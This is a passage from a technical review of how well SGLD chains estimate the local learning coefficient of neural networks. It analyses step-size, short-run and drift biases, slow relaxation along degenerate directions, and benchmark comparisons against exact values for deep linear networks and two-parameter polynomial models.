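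Shrinking η reduces both errors, but for a fixed number of steps it also shortens the sampling time, so the slow directions contribute even less. Vollmer and colleagues bound the mean squared error of a time average by a constant times η² + 1/(ηT), which is smallest when η scales as T^(−1/3). The second term measures random error and is the same quantity as the implicit localizing strength. The bound doesn't give a usable step size for a network, because its constant depends on how slowly the slowest direction relaxes.

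The localizing term, the short run and the inclusion of early steps in the average all lower the estimate, while the finite step and the minibatch noise raise it, so these biases can cancel. For example, with two quadratic directions, each should contribute ½, giving λ = 1. Suppose the stiff direction has ηa_i = 2, which doubles its contribution to 1, and the other is so flat that it contributes almost nothing during the short run. The estimate is then about 1, which is correct even though both contributions are wrong.

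### An example with four directions

With nβ = 1,000, γ = 1, η = 10⁻⁴ and T = 1,000, the sampling time is 0.1 and the implicit localizing strength is 10. The loss has four quadratic directions with very different curvatures, and λ = 2.

| Curvature h | nβh | Contribution at equilibrium | Contribution at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.455 | 0.303 |
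| 0.001 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.045 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Sum | | 1.21 | 0.85 |

The drop from 2 to 1.21 comes from measuring at a finite scale and would remain if the chain ran forever. Nearly all of it comes from the two flattest directions, for which nβh is no larger than γ. The further drop to 0.85 comes from the length of the run, mostly through the middle two directions. The estimate is 0.85 at the last step, 0.84 averaged over the last tenth of the run, and 0.70 averaged over the whole run.

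The next table shows how the sums change with the settings. Its last column includes the step-size error, still with full gradients.

| Settings | λ | Finite-scale average | End of run, tiny steps | End of run, actual steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| T tenfold | 2 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| nβ tenfold | 2 | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.47 |
| Both tenfold | 2 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.65 |

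A longer chain brings the estimate closer to the finite-scale average but doesn't change that average. Raising nβ moves the average towards λ, because nβ times the curvature exceeds γ in more directions. It also speeds up relaxation by increasing a_i, but here it raises ηa_i for the stiffest direction from 0.1 to 1, which increases that direction's contribution from 0.50 to 0.67. Raising nβ to 40,000 at the same η would make the chain diverge.

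In the third row, the chain's estimate of 1.47 is very close to the finite-scale average of 1.49 because two errors largely cancel. The stiffest direction's contribution is a third too high, and that of the direction with h = 0.001 is a third too low. A user who knew the correct average would wrongly conclude that the sampler works. Running this chain ten times longer removes most of the second error but leaves the first, so the estimate rises to 1.65, above that average. It is then closer to λ, but only by coincidence. Minibatch noise can produce the same kind of agreement. With the original settings and σ_i² = h_i, batches of about 37 examples would raise the estimate from 0.86 to 1.21, the finite-scale average for those settings.

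### When the starting point is on a slope

All of this assumed that w* is a minimum. On a pure slope with gradient g and no curvature, the chain drifts downhill, and its mean displacement after a sampling time s is −(nβ·g/γ)·(1 − exp(−γs/2)). The random part of the motion averages out, because the loss is linear. The expected estimate is

−((nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ) · (1 − exp(−γs/2)).

For long runs this tends to −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, the equilibrium value from Cai given earlier. Before the localizing term has had time to act, it is −(nβ)²‖g‖²·s/2, which does not depend on γ. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 1 and s = 0.1, a slope of 0.01 gives −4.9 at the end of the run and would give −100 at equilibrium. The four directions in the example can together contribute at most 2, before step-size and minibatch errors.

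The same gradient lowers the estimate less in a curved direction. If the chain runs long enough to reach the minimum and γ is small, the slope lowers the estimate by nβ·g²/(2h), which is nβ times the height of w* above the minimum in that direction. For g = 0.01 this is 0.05 when h = 1. When h = 10⁻⁵ the minimum is 1,000 units away, and a short chain behaves much as it would if the slope had no minimum.

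Slope and curvature compete from the first step. At the start of a run the estimate grows at the rate

½·nβ·(Σh_i − nβ·‖g‖²)

per unit of sampling time. This holds for any smooth loss, since the beginning of the run depends only on the first and second derivatives at w*. The estimate starts out negative whenever nβ‖g‖² exceeds the trace of the Hessian. In the four-direction example the trace is 1.011, so a gradient longer than 0.032 is enough at nβ = 1,000, and one longer than 0.010 at nβ = 10,000. Higher inverse temperatures are therefore less forgiving of unfinished training.

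In Cai's experiments with small image classifiers, the usual estimate averaged −3,161 over five networks after one epoch of training. At an inverse temperature of 10,000, the mean loss along the chain was therefore about 0.32 below the checkpoint's 0.79, so the chain was in effect still training the network. The estimate became positive between epochs 8 and 9 and reached 373 by epoch 100. The variance-based estimator has the same problem. For a purely linear loss, its equilibrium value is +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is equal in size to the usual estimate's but opposite in sign, and a user can't tell from a large positive value alone that anything is wrong.

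A negative estimate can therefore mean that the chain drifted downhill, by an amount that depends on the sampling time as well as the slope. A direction with negative curvature (h_i < 0) also contributes a negative amount, even when g is zero, and the displacement along it grows exponentially if nβ|h_i| exceeds γ. Short chains also give negative estimates for Pythia language models. A positive estimate doesn't rule out drift, because positive contributions from stiff directions can outweigh it. If the slope of 0.01 lay along a fifth, perfectly flat direction, the example's total at the end of the run would be about −4. With the same drift but thirty stiff directions instead of one, the total would be about +10.

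## What happens along flat and nearly flat directions?

If the loss were quadratic in every direction, λ would always be d/2 and would not need to be estimated. It falls below d/2 because of degenerate directions, along which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically or not at all. A chain explores these same directions most slowly.

### How long a degenerate direction takes

Suppose the loss rises as c·u^(2k) along one direction, and leave out the localizing term for now. The chain then follows

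du = −k·nβc·u^(2k−1) ds + dB.

If we measure u in units of (nβc)^(−1/(2k)) and sampling time in units of (nβc)^(−1/k), both nβ and c drop out of the equation. The equilibrium width therefore scales as (nβc)^(−1/(2k)), and the relaxation time as (nβc)^(−1/k).

A larger nβ shortens the relaxation time, but it also forces the user to take smaller steps. The stiffest direction, with curvature h_max, limits η to about 1/(nβh_max). The number of steps needed is then roughly

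h_max · c^(−1/k) · (nβ)^(1−1/k).

The number of steps needed doesn't depend on nβ for a quadratic direction (k = 1), but it grows with nβ for a degenerate one, so getting closer to the low-temperature limit takes more steps there. The table shows the scales at nβ = 72,000, which is what the rule β = 1/log n gives for a million examples, with c = h_max = 1 and numerical factors of order one omitted.

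| Loss | Contribution to λ | Equilibrium width | Relaxation time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 1/2 | 0.004 | 0.000014 | 1 |
| u⁴ | 1/4 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 270 |
| u⁸ | 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 4,400 |
| u¹⁶ | 1/16 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 18,000 |

These step counts are feasible, but they optimistically assume that the constants equal 1. A quartic direction with c = 10⁻⁴ needs 100 times as many steps, and a largest curvature of 100 multiplies the count by another 100.

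Quartic and steeper powers do occur in networks. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) considers a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights have both collapsed to zero. If both sets of weights grow in proportion to t, the unit's output grows as tᵏ, where k is 2 for a ReLU or GELU activation and 3 for a squared ReLU, so the loss rises as t⁴ or t⁶. In a deep linear network, k can be as high as the number of layers. Shirodkar measures k at a fixed checkpoint without sampling, by stepping along the direction and recording how fast the Fisher information grows. For a GELU transformer block, the measured k was 1.95, compared with the 2 expected from the architecture. The sixteenth power in the table is more artificial. It comes from a one-parameter model that Lau and colleagues built to mix two functions with weights w⁸ and 1 − w⁸.

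The order at which the loss grows along a single line doesn't determine λ by itself. For a dead ReLU unit with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, the loss is proportional to a²b². The loss grows as the fourth power of distance along the diagonal a = b, but the pair has λ = 1/2, like the earlier example u²v².

Before a quartic direction relaxes, the coordinate spreads almost freely, with variance s and mean fourth power 3s², so it contributes about 3nβc·s². With the transformer settings of Carroll and colleagues (nβ = 30 and sampling time s = 0.2) and c = 0.01, the contribution is about 0.03 at the end of the run, an eighth of the 1/4 it reaches once relaxed. It grows in proportion to s², whereas the contribution of an unrelaxed quadratic direction grows in proportion to s.

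This difference may explain why the ratio of late to overall averages in Ji and colleagues' runs was 1.89, which is too high for quadratic directions. Unrelaxed quartic directions would give a ratio of up to 2.0. A starting point slightly away from a minimum could produce the same pattern, so the ratio alone isn't evidence of degeneracy.

### Directions that are exactly flat

Some directions are flat because of a symmetry. For example, a classifier's output probabilities do not change if every class score rises by the same amount, so adding the same vector to the output weights of every class leaves the loss unchanged. This flat direction is a straight line. It contributes zero to the estimate however far the chain drifts along it, and zero is the correct value, so a short chain makes no error here.

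Other symmetries follow curves. The loss (ab − 1)² is zero along the hyperbola ab = 1, where one weight grows as the other shrinks. Along the tangent at (1, 1), where a = 1 + t and b = 1 − t, the loss is t⁴. Shirodkar warns that a curved symmetry like this can be mistaken for a true quartic direction if we check only the tangent. A Langevin chain can follow the curved valley because the loss rises steeply on both sides. Once the direction across the valley has relaxed, it contributes 1/2 to the estimate wherever the chain is, and drifting along the valley adds nothing.

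*Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures* (Gong, He and Shen, 2025) shows how long a chain needs to explore a whole valley of this kind when the valley floor is a smooth, closed surface with quadratic walls. At low enough temperature, the time depends on the shape of the floor (through the lowest nonzero eigenvalue of its Laplacian) and not on the temperature. A circular valley of radius r takes about 2r² in sampling time. The number of steps then grows in proportion to nβ, which is also the limit of the formula above as k goes to infinity. The theorem excludes minima that are flatter than quadratic across the valley.

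### Directions that are nearly flat

A direction with a small positive curvature adds a full 1/2 to λ, but under the quadratic formula a short chain gives nearly the same estimate for it as for a flat direction. The estimate for a quartic direction is also close to that for a flat one unless (nβc)^(1/2) is well above γ + 1/(ηT).

*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) tests how much curvature it takes to change the estimate. It starts with data on a flat hyperplane, which makes some weight directions irrelevant to the loss, and then adds a Gaussian bump of height A. In theory, any bump, however small, removes the degeneracy and raises the coefficient from about 9.9 to about 12. The estimates instead rose smoothly with A. They began to rise above the flat-data value near A = 0.1 for a wide bump, but stayed close to it until A reached 1 for a narrow bump that few data points touched.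 The paper attributes this to a thermal noise floor in the sampler. The quadratic formula also predicts a smooth rise, even with no sampling noise in the chain's average, because a small bump adds only a little curvature.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates the coefficient inside an eight-dimensional slice of a large language model's weight space, using two chains of 50 steps at each of three temperatures. The coefficient should be 4 if the loss is quadratic in all eight directions, 2 if it is quartic in all eight, and nearly 0 if the slice is flat. But the curvature in the slice was so small that the localizing term dominated it, and the paper concludes that the absolute value of the estimate could not distinguish a regular minimum from a singular one for any direction it tested. Extrapolating across the three temperatures did not fix this.

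A low estimate may therefore mean that a model has many degenerate directions or merely many shallow ones.

### Flat directions that lead to different geometry

In the earlier example u²v⁴, λ is 1/2 in the flat valley along the v-axis, but 1/4 everywhere on the line v = 0, including the origin. Suppose a chain starts in that valley, at u = 0, v = 1.

At a fixed v, the coordinate u sits in a quadratic bowl of curvature 2v⁴. It relaxes quickly to a variance of 1/(2nβv⁴). The slope of the loss in the v direction is 4u²v³, which vanishes on the valley floor, but noise keeps pushing u off the floor. Putting in the average of u² gives a drift of −½ · nβ · 4v³/(2nβv⁴) = −1/v, so that

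dv = −(1/v) ds + dB.

The chain is thus pulled towards v = 0 even though the valley floor is level, because the valley widens as v shrinks and so contains more low-loss points there. Integrating out u gives the same result. Away from v = 0, and leaving out the localizing term, the density of v is proportional to 1/v². This does not depend on the inverse temperature, so cooling the chain does not weaken the pull.

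Starting from v = 1, the chain takes an average sampling time of 1 to reach v = 0, and half of all chains get there by 0.42. In the low-temperature limit, the probability of arriving by time s is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 1/s. Until the chain reaches v = 0, u contributes 1/2 wherever the chain is in the valley, so the chain's movement doesn't affect the estimate. Afterwards the chain moves along the other axis, where v is a quartic direction, and the estimate drops to 1/4. The table gives the expected estimate at the last step of a chain with no localizing term.

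| Sampling time | Chance of having reached v = 0 | Same chance without the pull | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At nβ = 72,000, a step size of 10⁻⁶ keeps the step-size error at the starting point below 4%. With this step size, the first row corresponds to 10,000 steps and the fifth to a million. The 10,000-step chain gives the local coefficient at w*, where it started. Running the chain for a million steps brings it closer to equilibrium, but moves the estimate partway to the coefficient of a more degenerate neighbour.

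The localizing term can prevent this if it is strong enough. With γ = 1, the finite-scale average for this starting point is 0.25, so even a perfect sampler would give the neighbour's value. With γ = 20 it is 0.50. (As nβ goes to infinity the value for γ = 20 would also fall to 1/4, but only once nβ is of the order of 10¹⁵.)

### A theorem about the pull

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, shows that this behaviour occurs for any real-analytic loss with minimum value zero, provided the diffusion starts where the loss is zero and its noise has the same strength in every direction. Larsson divides the zero set into strata of points with the same λ and multiplicity. One stratum is deeper, or more singular, than another if its λ is smaller, or if their λs are equal and its multiplicity is larger.

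The theorem concerns the diffusion's Dirichlet form, an integral of products of gradients that determines how the process moves. As the inverse temperature goes to infinity, the suitably rescaled form converges on each stratum to a limiting form. This limiting form describes a random motion that stays inside the stratum until it leaves the domain under study or hits a deeper stratum. Heuristically, the chain should eventually reach the deepest stratum it can get to by moving continuously through the zero set.

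For u²v⁴, the limiting form weights points on the v-axis by 1/v². The integral of this weight is infinite near the origin, and the process cannot leave the origin once it reaches it. On the u-axis the weight is 1/√|u|, whose integral near the origin is finite, so a chain there can cross the origin and continue along the axis.

Larsson proves that the forms converge, but does not prove that the diffusion itself converges to the limiting motion or that the motions on successive strata join into a single process. The result gives no convergence rate at finite nβ, where published estimates are made. It requires a real-analytic loss, which rules out ReLU networks. It also requires noise of equal strength in every direction, which is true of the noise SGLD injects but not of minibatch noise. The loss is the empirical loss on a fixed dataset, whereas λ is defined from the population loss. Larsson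 leaves open whether a similar result holds along sets of near-minimizers, the more realistic case for a trained network.

The theorem still holds with a Gaussian penalty. Larsson treats weight decay, a penalty centred on zero, and finds that it only reweights the limiting motion by the same Gaussian. The same argument works for a penalty centred on w*. For a fixed γ, the localizing term therefore makes distant strata less likely but still reachable.

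### Which neighbourhood does the estimate describe?

Hitchcock and Hoogland's definition addresses this problem by requiring that no equally good point in the neighbourhood be more degenerate than w*. Lau and colleagues need the same condition to connect λ(w*) with the Bayesian free energy in a ball around w*. For the point (0, 1), any ball of radius less than 1 meets this condition. A larger ball contains part of the line v = 0, so the volume exponent of the whole ball is 1/4.

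A small enough ball around w* always satisfies the condition. Larsson shows that λ is lower semicontinuous on the zero set, so all minima close enough to w* have a coefficient at least as large as its own. But the theorem doesn't give a radius, and an SGLD chain isn't confined to a ball. The region the chain covers depends on γ and the sampling time, and no user has checked whether that region satisfies the condition, because that would require knowing λ throughout it.

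In the example, a chain started at a general point v₀ on the v-axis can measure λ = 1/2 only if it runs long enough for u to relax, which takes about 1/(nβv₀⁴), but stops well before it reaches v = 0, which takes about v₀². Both are possible only if v₀ is much larger than (nβ)^(−1/6). This threshold is 0.16 at nβ = 72,000. At nβ = 30 it is 0.57, so no chain length isolates the coefficient at a starting point of v₀ = 0.5.

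The value 1/2 may be useful to someone studying the exact parameters that training produced, and 1/4 to someone studying the basin that contains them. Cai treats the localization radius as part of what a finite probe measures. In Cai's runs, the variance-based estimate fell early in training and rose late in training in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization scale, so a pattern over training can remain when the neighbourhood changes, even if the values differ.

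### Do real networks show such a pull?

The best evidence comes from ordinary training and measures curvature rather than λ. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) use the toy loss ½g(y)x², in which averaging over the stiff coordinate x produces a drift towards smaller g. (Their formula for the drift lacks a factor of ½. The correct stationary density of y is proportional to 1/√g.) They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and built low-loss paths between independently trained networks. Along these paths the loss stayed nearly constant, but the curvature rose away from the endpoints. When they started a network partway along a path and trained it with updates confined to the path, it drifted back to the nearer endpoint, in one case even though the loss increased. The drift was faster with smaller batches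 and larger learning rates, and networks that started further from an endpoint took longer to return.

This result is partly reassuring for learning-coefficient estimates. The endpoints are minima that training found, and the curvature is lower around them than further along the paths, so a chain that starts at such a minimum may be pulled back toward it. A change in curvature alone also doesn't change λ. However, the experiment covered only selected one-dimensional paths, and the networks left those paths in other directions when they weren't confined to them.

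SGD and SGLD can also behave differently around degenerate minima. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports simulations of plain SGD on two-dimensional losses in which a line of minima leads to a more degenerate point. SGD moves along the line to that point if the loss is quadratic across the line, but stops on the line if the loss is degenerate across it too, because minibatch noise vanishes along degenerate directions. SGLD adds noise of fixed strength in every direction, so it can keep moving where SGD stops. An estimate from a long chain may therefore describe parameters that training would never reach.

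In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) propose that SGD late in training moves like a particle diffusing through a porous material. In their experiments, the distance travelled grew more slowly than the square root of time. They model it as t^(1/d_walk), where d_walk = 2λ/d_s and d_s describes how fast the visited volume grows. If SGLD chains behaved this way, √(ηT) would overstate how far they get. But SGLD's injected noise gives ordinary square-root spreading along a straight flat direction. The total distance can still grow more slowly than that, because the chain stops spreading along the stiffer directions one after another. A slow displacement curve would therefore not be enough to show that these chains move like a particle in a porous material.

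The chain's pull towards more degenerate minima and its slow relaxation along degenerate directions both lower the estimate. The pull can't lower it at a point that is already the most degenerate one available. Hitchcock and Hoogland find that SGLD underestimates the coefficient at such points in deep linear networks, so slow relaxation is the more likely cause there.

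## Do the estimates agree with learning coefficients known exactly?

The most direct test of a chain is to run it on a network whose learning coefficient λ is known exactly. Few networks qualify, because calculating λ normally requires Hironaka's change of coordinates, which nobody can carry out for a network of realistic size. The main exception is deep linear networks, where λ can be calculated exactly even with 100 million parameters. The estimates for these networks are often close to the exact values, but the tests use different chains, starting points and step sizes from most applications.

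### Why deep linear networks have exact values

The output of a deep linear network depends only on the product of its N matrices. If the target is also a matrix, the minima of the loss are the factorizations of the target into N matrices. Changing the basis between two layers gives another factorization with the same λ, and the ranks of the partial products determine which factorizations are related in this way. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest λ among the minima. Later that year Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi supplied the geometry needed to compute λ at any minimum. For these networks λ is half the local codimension, which is the number of independent conditions that define the largest family of minima through the point.

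For a small case, take two layers, each a 2×2 matrix, and a target of zero. There are eight parameters. With inputs of unit variance the loss is ‖BA‖², where A is the first layer and B the second, and it is zero on three families of minima:

- B = 0 and A is arbitrary, which takes four conditions.
- A = 0 and B is arbitrary, which also takes four.
- A and B both have rank 1, and B sends the output of A to zero. A has three free parameters and B then has two, so this family takes only three conditions.

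If A is the identity and B is zero, only the first family is nearby. The loss rises quadratically in the four entries of B, so λ = 2. If both matrices are zero, all three families meet and the largest one determines λ, which is 3/2. Every second derivative of the loss vanishes at that point, so counting quadratic directions would give 0. Half the parameter count would give 4.

When all layers have the same width p and the target has rank r, Aoyagi's formula, as Hitchcock and Hoogland restate it, simplifies to

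λ_min = ½·r(2p − r) + [(N + 1)(p − r)² + a(N − a)] / (4N),

where a is the remainder when p − r is divided by N. The small case has N = 2, p = 2 and r = 0, which gives 3/2 again. A network with ten layers of width 100 and a target of rank 25 has λ_min = 3,735, and half its parameter count is 50,000. At a minimum where only one layer is rank-deficient, the other nine determine that layer completely, so λ = 100²/2 = 5,000.

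### The first large test

Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million. They used the same step size and chain length for every network in a class. The estimates followed Aoyagi's formula across the whole range, whether the chain started at the parameters that had generated the data or at parameters found by 50,000 steps of SGD. This is strong evidence that the estimates depend on geometry, because λ varied widely within a class while the settings stayed fixed, and the estimates were right in absolute terms.

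However, the estimates were compared with λ_min, and the chains started at randomly generated minima, where λ_min is only a lower bound on the local learning coefficient. In the ten-layer example, an estimate of 3,735 at the less degenerate minimum would match λ_min exactly but be 25% below the true local value. Lau and colleagues acknowledge the distinction. They did not expect λ to differ much between minima of these networks, but they did not know whether it does.

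The data also made the task easier. The outputs had no noise, so the training loss was zero at the true parameters, its lowest possible value. A chain started there cannot reach a lower loss, so its estimate cannot be negative. Per-example gradients are also zero there, so minibatch noise is small nearby. At a language model checkpoint, the loss can still fall and per-example gradients are not zero.

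Some chains diverged, and the results exclude them. The largest class has 54 runs, while the others have 93 to 100. Lau and colleagues attribute the differences partly to these failures and partly to limits on compute.

### A benchmark with the right answer at each minimum

Hitchcock and Hoogland avoided the lower-bound problem by constructing minima whose own λ they could calculate. At the most degenerate minima, which they call "special", λ equals λ_min, so the formula applies even to networks of 100 million parameters. For "generic" minima, they chose the rank of each layer at random, which on average gives less degenerate points. Finding λ there requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited the generic tests to networks of about 10,000 parameters.

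Each experiment used 100 problems, a million data points, batches of 500, γ = 1 and nβ of about 72,000. One chain of 50,000 steps ran on each problem, with the first 90% discarded. At these settings the finite-scale average can be very close to λ. In the small case above, with both matrices at zero, λ is 1.5 and a perfect sampler would return about 1.49. Large errors in the benchmark therefore probably come from the chains.

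They compared five samplers:

- plain SGLD;
- RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which gives each parameter its own step size, larger where recent gradients have been small;
- an Adam-like version, which also averages the gradient over recent steps;
- SGHMC, which adds momentum and friction;
- SGNHT, which adjusts the friction as it runs.

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error at special points was about zero. For SGLD, many runs broke down at those step sizes, and the average includes only the runs that didn't. That average may also be near zero only because step-size and short-run errors cancel, as they did in the quadratic examples.

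The RMSProp and Adam-like versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had a better combination of average error and spread. This makes sense if slow relaxation is the main difficulty, because these versions take larger steps in directions where the loss is shallow. The advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, smaller at 100 million, and doubtful at 100,000.

The samplers ranked differently in the small networks, which had both generic and special minima. SGLD was accurate at generic minima but underestimated λ at special ones, and increasing its step size at special minima mostly caused more runs to fail. SGHMC and SGNHT were the best overall and did about equally well at both kinds. The RMSProp and Adam-like versions systematically overestimated λ at generic minima but did so little or not at all at special ones. All five samplers' estimates varied more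 at special minima.

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. Of the errors described in earlier sections, only the finite step and minibatch noise raise an estimate. Another possible cause is that the per-parameter step sizes change as the chain moves, and the published pseudocode has no correction term for this. Fixed step sizes would leave the target distribution unchanged, because the sampler scales the noise to match.

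This comparison used the step size that gave each sampler its best average accuracy. Choosing it that way requires knowing λ, which is unknown for an ordinary network. Lau and colleagues recommend a method that works without knowing λ. They compute how often an exact sampler would accept each step and aim for an acceptance rate of 0.90 to 0.95. (A rate that is too low calls for a smaller step, although their appendix says the opposite.) This method detects steps that are too large but not runs that are too short, since a chain that has barely moved can have an acceptance rate near 1.

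When the exact coefficient is unknown, it also matters whether users can tell that a sampler has failed. Above a certain step size, the RMSProp version returns values far above the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count, so the failure is easy to see. The Adam-like version gets worse gradually, with no clear sign of failure. Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the coefficient of individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer during training. The RMSProp version gave similar curves at different step sizes, while SGLD's curves were inconsistent. There is no exact value for these heads, so the result shows that the RMSProp version is more stable but not that it is more accurate.

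### Does the order survive when the values are wrong?

Many applications depend only on whether λ rises or falls. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore computed an order-preservation rate, the share of pairs of networks that the estimates ranked correctly. In the larger models, the RMSProp and Adam-like versions had high rates over a wider range of step sizes than the others. For both, the order also became reliable at smaller step sizes than the estimated values did, so inaccurate estimates can still rank these networks well.

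This test is easier than it sounds, because the networks within a class differ greatly in size. In the 100K class, the widths range from 50 to 500. By the formula above, λ at a special minimum is always between about a quarter and a half of the squared width, while the squared width varies by a factor of 100. Ranking the networks by width alone, without any sampling, would put roughly 19 pairs in 20 in the right order. The comparison between samplers is still informative, since they were all tested on the same networks. But a high rate of correctly ordered pairs does not show that a chain can order checkpoints of a single network, where the width is fixed and λ may change by a few percent.

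### How far do the tested chains resemble those in use?

The tested chains had up to 50,000 steps. In their own applications, Lau and colleagues used 2,000 to 3,000 steps for image networks, 400 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and 200 draws per chain for a small language model. But comparing step counts can mislead, because the deep linear networks needed very small steps. It is more informative to ask which quadratic directions have time to relax. A direction with curvature h relaxes in a time of about 2/(nβh), so a run of sampling time ηT reaches directions with curvature above roughly 2/(nβ·ηT).

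| Runs | Steps | nβ·ηT | Lowest curvature that relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, linear, 1K and 10K parameters | 10,000 | 43 | 0.05 |
| Lau and colleagues, linear, 100K | 50,000 | 360 | 0.006 |
| Lau and colleagues, linear, 1M | 50,000 | 180 | 0.01 |
| Lau and colleagues, linear, 10M and 100M | 50,000 | 72 | 0.03 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 2,500 to 3,000 | 2.3 to 2.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
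| Carroll and colleagues, transformers | 4,000 | 6 | 0.3 |

The tests on linear networks reached curvatures about 15 to 160 times lower than the ResNet18 runs did. Whether that matters depends on how many directions of a trained network have curvatures between those two levels, which the tests can't measure.

The benchmark networks also have few shallow quadratic directions, the kind that short chains miss. For numerical stability, Hitchcock and Hoogland built the weights so that the nonzero singular values of every layer, and of the partial products, lie between about 0.37 and 2.7. Directions in these networks therefore tend to be either fairly stiff or degenerate. In contrast, the 200-direction example, in which a short run lost almost half the estimate, had 100 shallow quadratic directions.

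Every chain in the benchmark also started at an exact minimum of the population loss, so the results leave out the error that comes from starting where the gradient is nonzero. That error can outweigh all the others at a checkpoint saved before training has converged.

### Losses that are flatter than quadratic

The codimension rule makes deep linear networks solvable, but it also limits what they can test. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For a loss of u⁴, for example, the minimum has codimension 1, but λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore warn that deep linear networks don't show the full extent of possible degeneracy. Even at a special minimum, a chain can give the right estimate by moving onto the largest nearby family of minima, where the estimate is half the number of quadratic directions across the family. In the small case, the chain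 would leave the origin and settle near the rank-1 family, which has three such directions, so the estimate would be 3/2.

Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, provide a test with stronger degeneracy. Their algorithm computes λ exactly for any loss that behaves like a polynomial in two variables. They apply it to networks in which two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, fill a 2×2 matrix with entries θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁², θ₁² and θ₂². The network applies this matrix L times and raises each value to the power r between applications. The target is zero, and the chain starts at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. With a single layer, the loss behaves like (θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴, which has one quadratic and one quartic direction, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. More layers make the loss much flatter. The results for r = 2 are:

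| Layers L | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 = 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 = 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

With r = 3 and r = 4, SGLD also underestimated λ in every run that finished, and it broke down numerically in the three largest cases.

All the runs used γ = 1, a step size of 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, which is a sampling time of 0.1. In that time, a coordinate that the loss doesn't constrain spreads by about 0.3. With five layers and r = 2, the loss rises as the 62nd power of distance along most lines through the minimum, so it is negligible until that distance is near 1. Few draws get far enough for the loss to affect them. A longer run would help, but with γ = 1 the localizing term also starts to matter at a distance of about 1, so even a perfect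 sampler might not return λ.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues show that settings that give an estimate within 10% of the exact learning coefficient on one model can give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four on a more degenerate model with the same two parameters. This does not prove that SGLD must fail on such losses because, as they point out, they used one fixed setting and the estimator is sensitive to its settings.

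The estimates match the order of the exact values better than the values themselves. The finished runs cover ten different exact values of λ, which makes 45 pairs, and the estimates put 42 of them in the right order. All ten networks have the same number of parameters, so this isn't just an effect of size, but the exact values span a factor of 40, from 3/4 (one layer) down to 3/160 (four layers with r = 3). The three mistakes each swap neighboring values in the ranking: 3/16 and 3/20, 1/20 and 1/28, and 3/124 and 3/160.

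### Trained networks with partial reference values

Ordinary nonlinear networks allow only indirect checks. In one, Lau and colleagues found that SGLD agreed with a full-gradient sampler that corrects its own step errors, using a small ReLU network and datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. But both samplers used the same step size and starting point, so if the runs were too short for the slow directions to relax, both estimates would be low by a similar amount and still agree.

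Besides measuring dead directions directly, Shirodkar ran SGLD on small transformers trained on modular addition. After a search over a 5×5 grid of settings, the estimate for one whole network was 116.7 ± 2.2, and the chains agreed with one another. On a related network with a different activation function, the same settings gave an estimate of 157 ± 57 and a Gelman–Rubin statistic of 1.30, which indicates that the chains disagreed. In a larger comparison, no single setting worked for all 18 checkpoints. Even with a separate search for each checkpoint, Shirodkar had to drop seven because the estimate was negative or the chains had not converged.

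The estimate for just one feed-forward block of the first network was 147 ± 2, higher than the estimate for the whole network. This could not happen with equal settings on a quadratic loss at equilibrium, because freezing the other weights can only remove contributions to the estimate. Either the settings differed, or at least one of the two numbers isn't an equilibrium count of quadratic directions. Comparing the chains did not reveal the problem, because they agreed with each other.

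The coefficient of a single dead unit was harder to estimate. Direct measurement showed that the loss rises as the sixth power of distance along the dead direction, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1/6. SGLD restricted to that unit gave negative values, and no setting fixed this. The coefficient is small compared with the uncertainty of about 2 in the successful estimates above, so even modest noise or drift could hide it.

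SGLD did better on an entire dead block. In one transformer, training had shrunk the input to the feed-forward block until it was practically constant, so the block's weights had almost no effect and its learning coefficient should be close to zero. SGLD estimated it at 0.4, compared with 17 to 756 for the same block in networks trained with six other optimizers.

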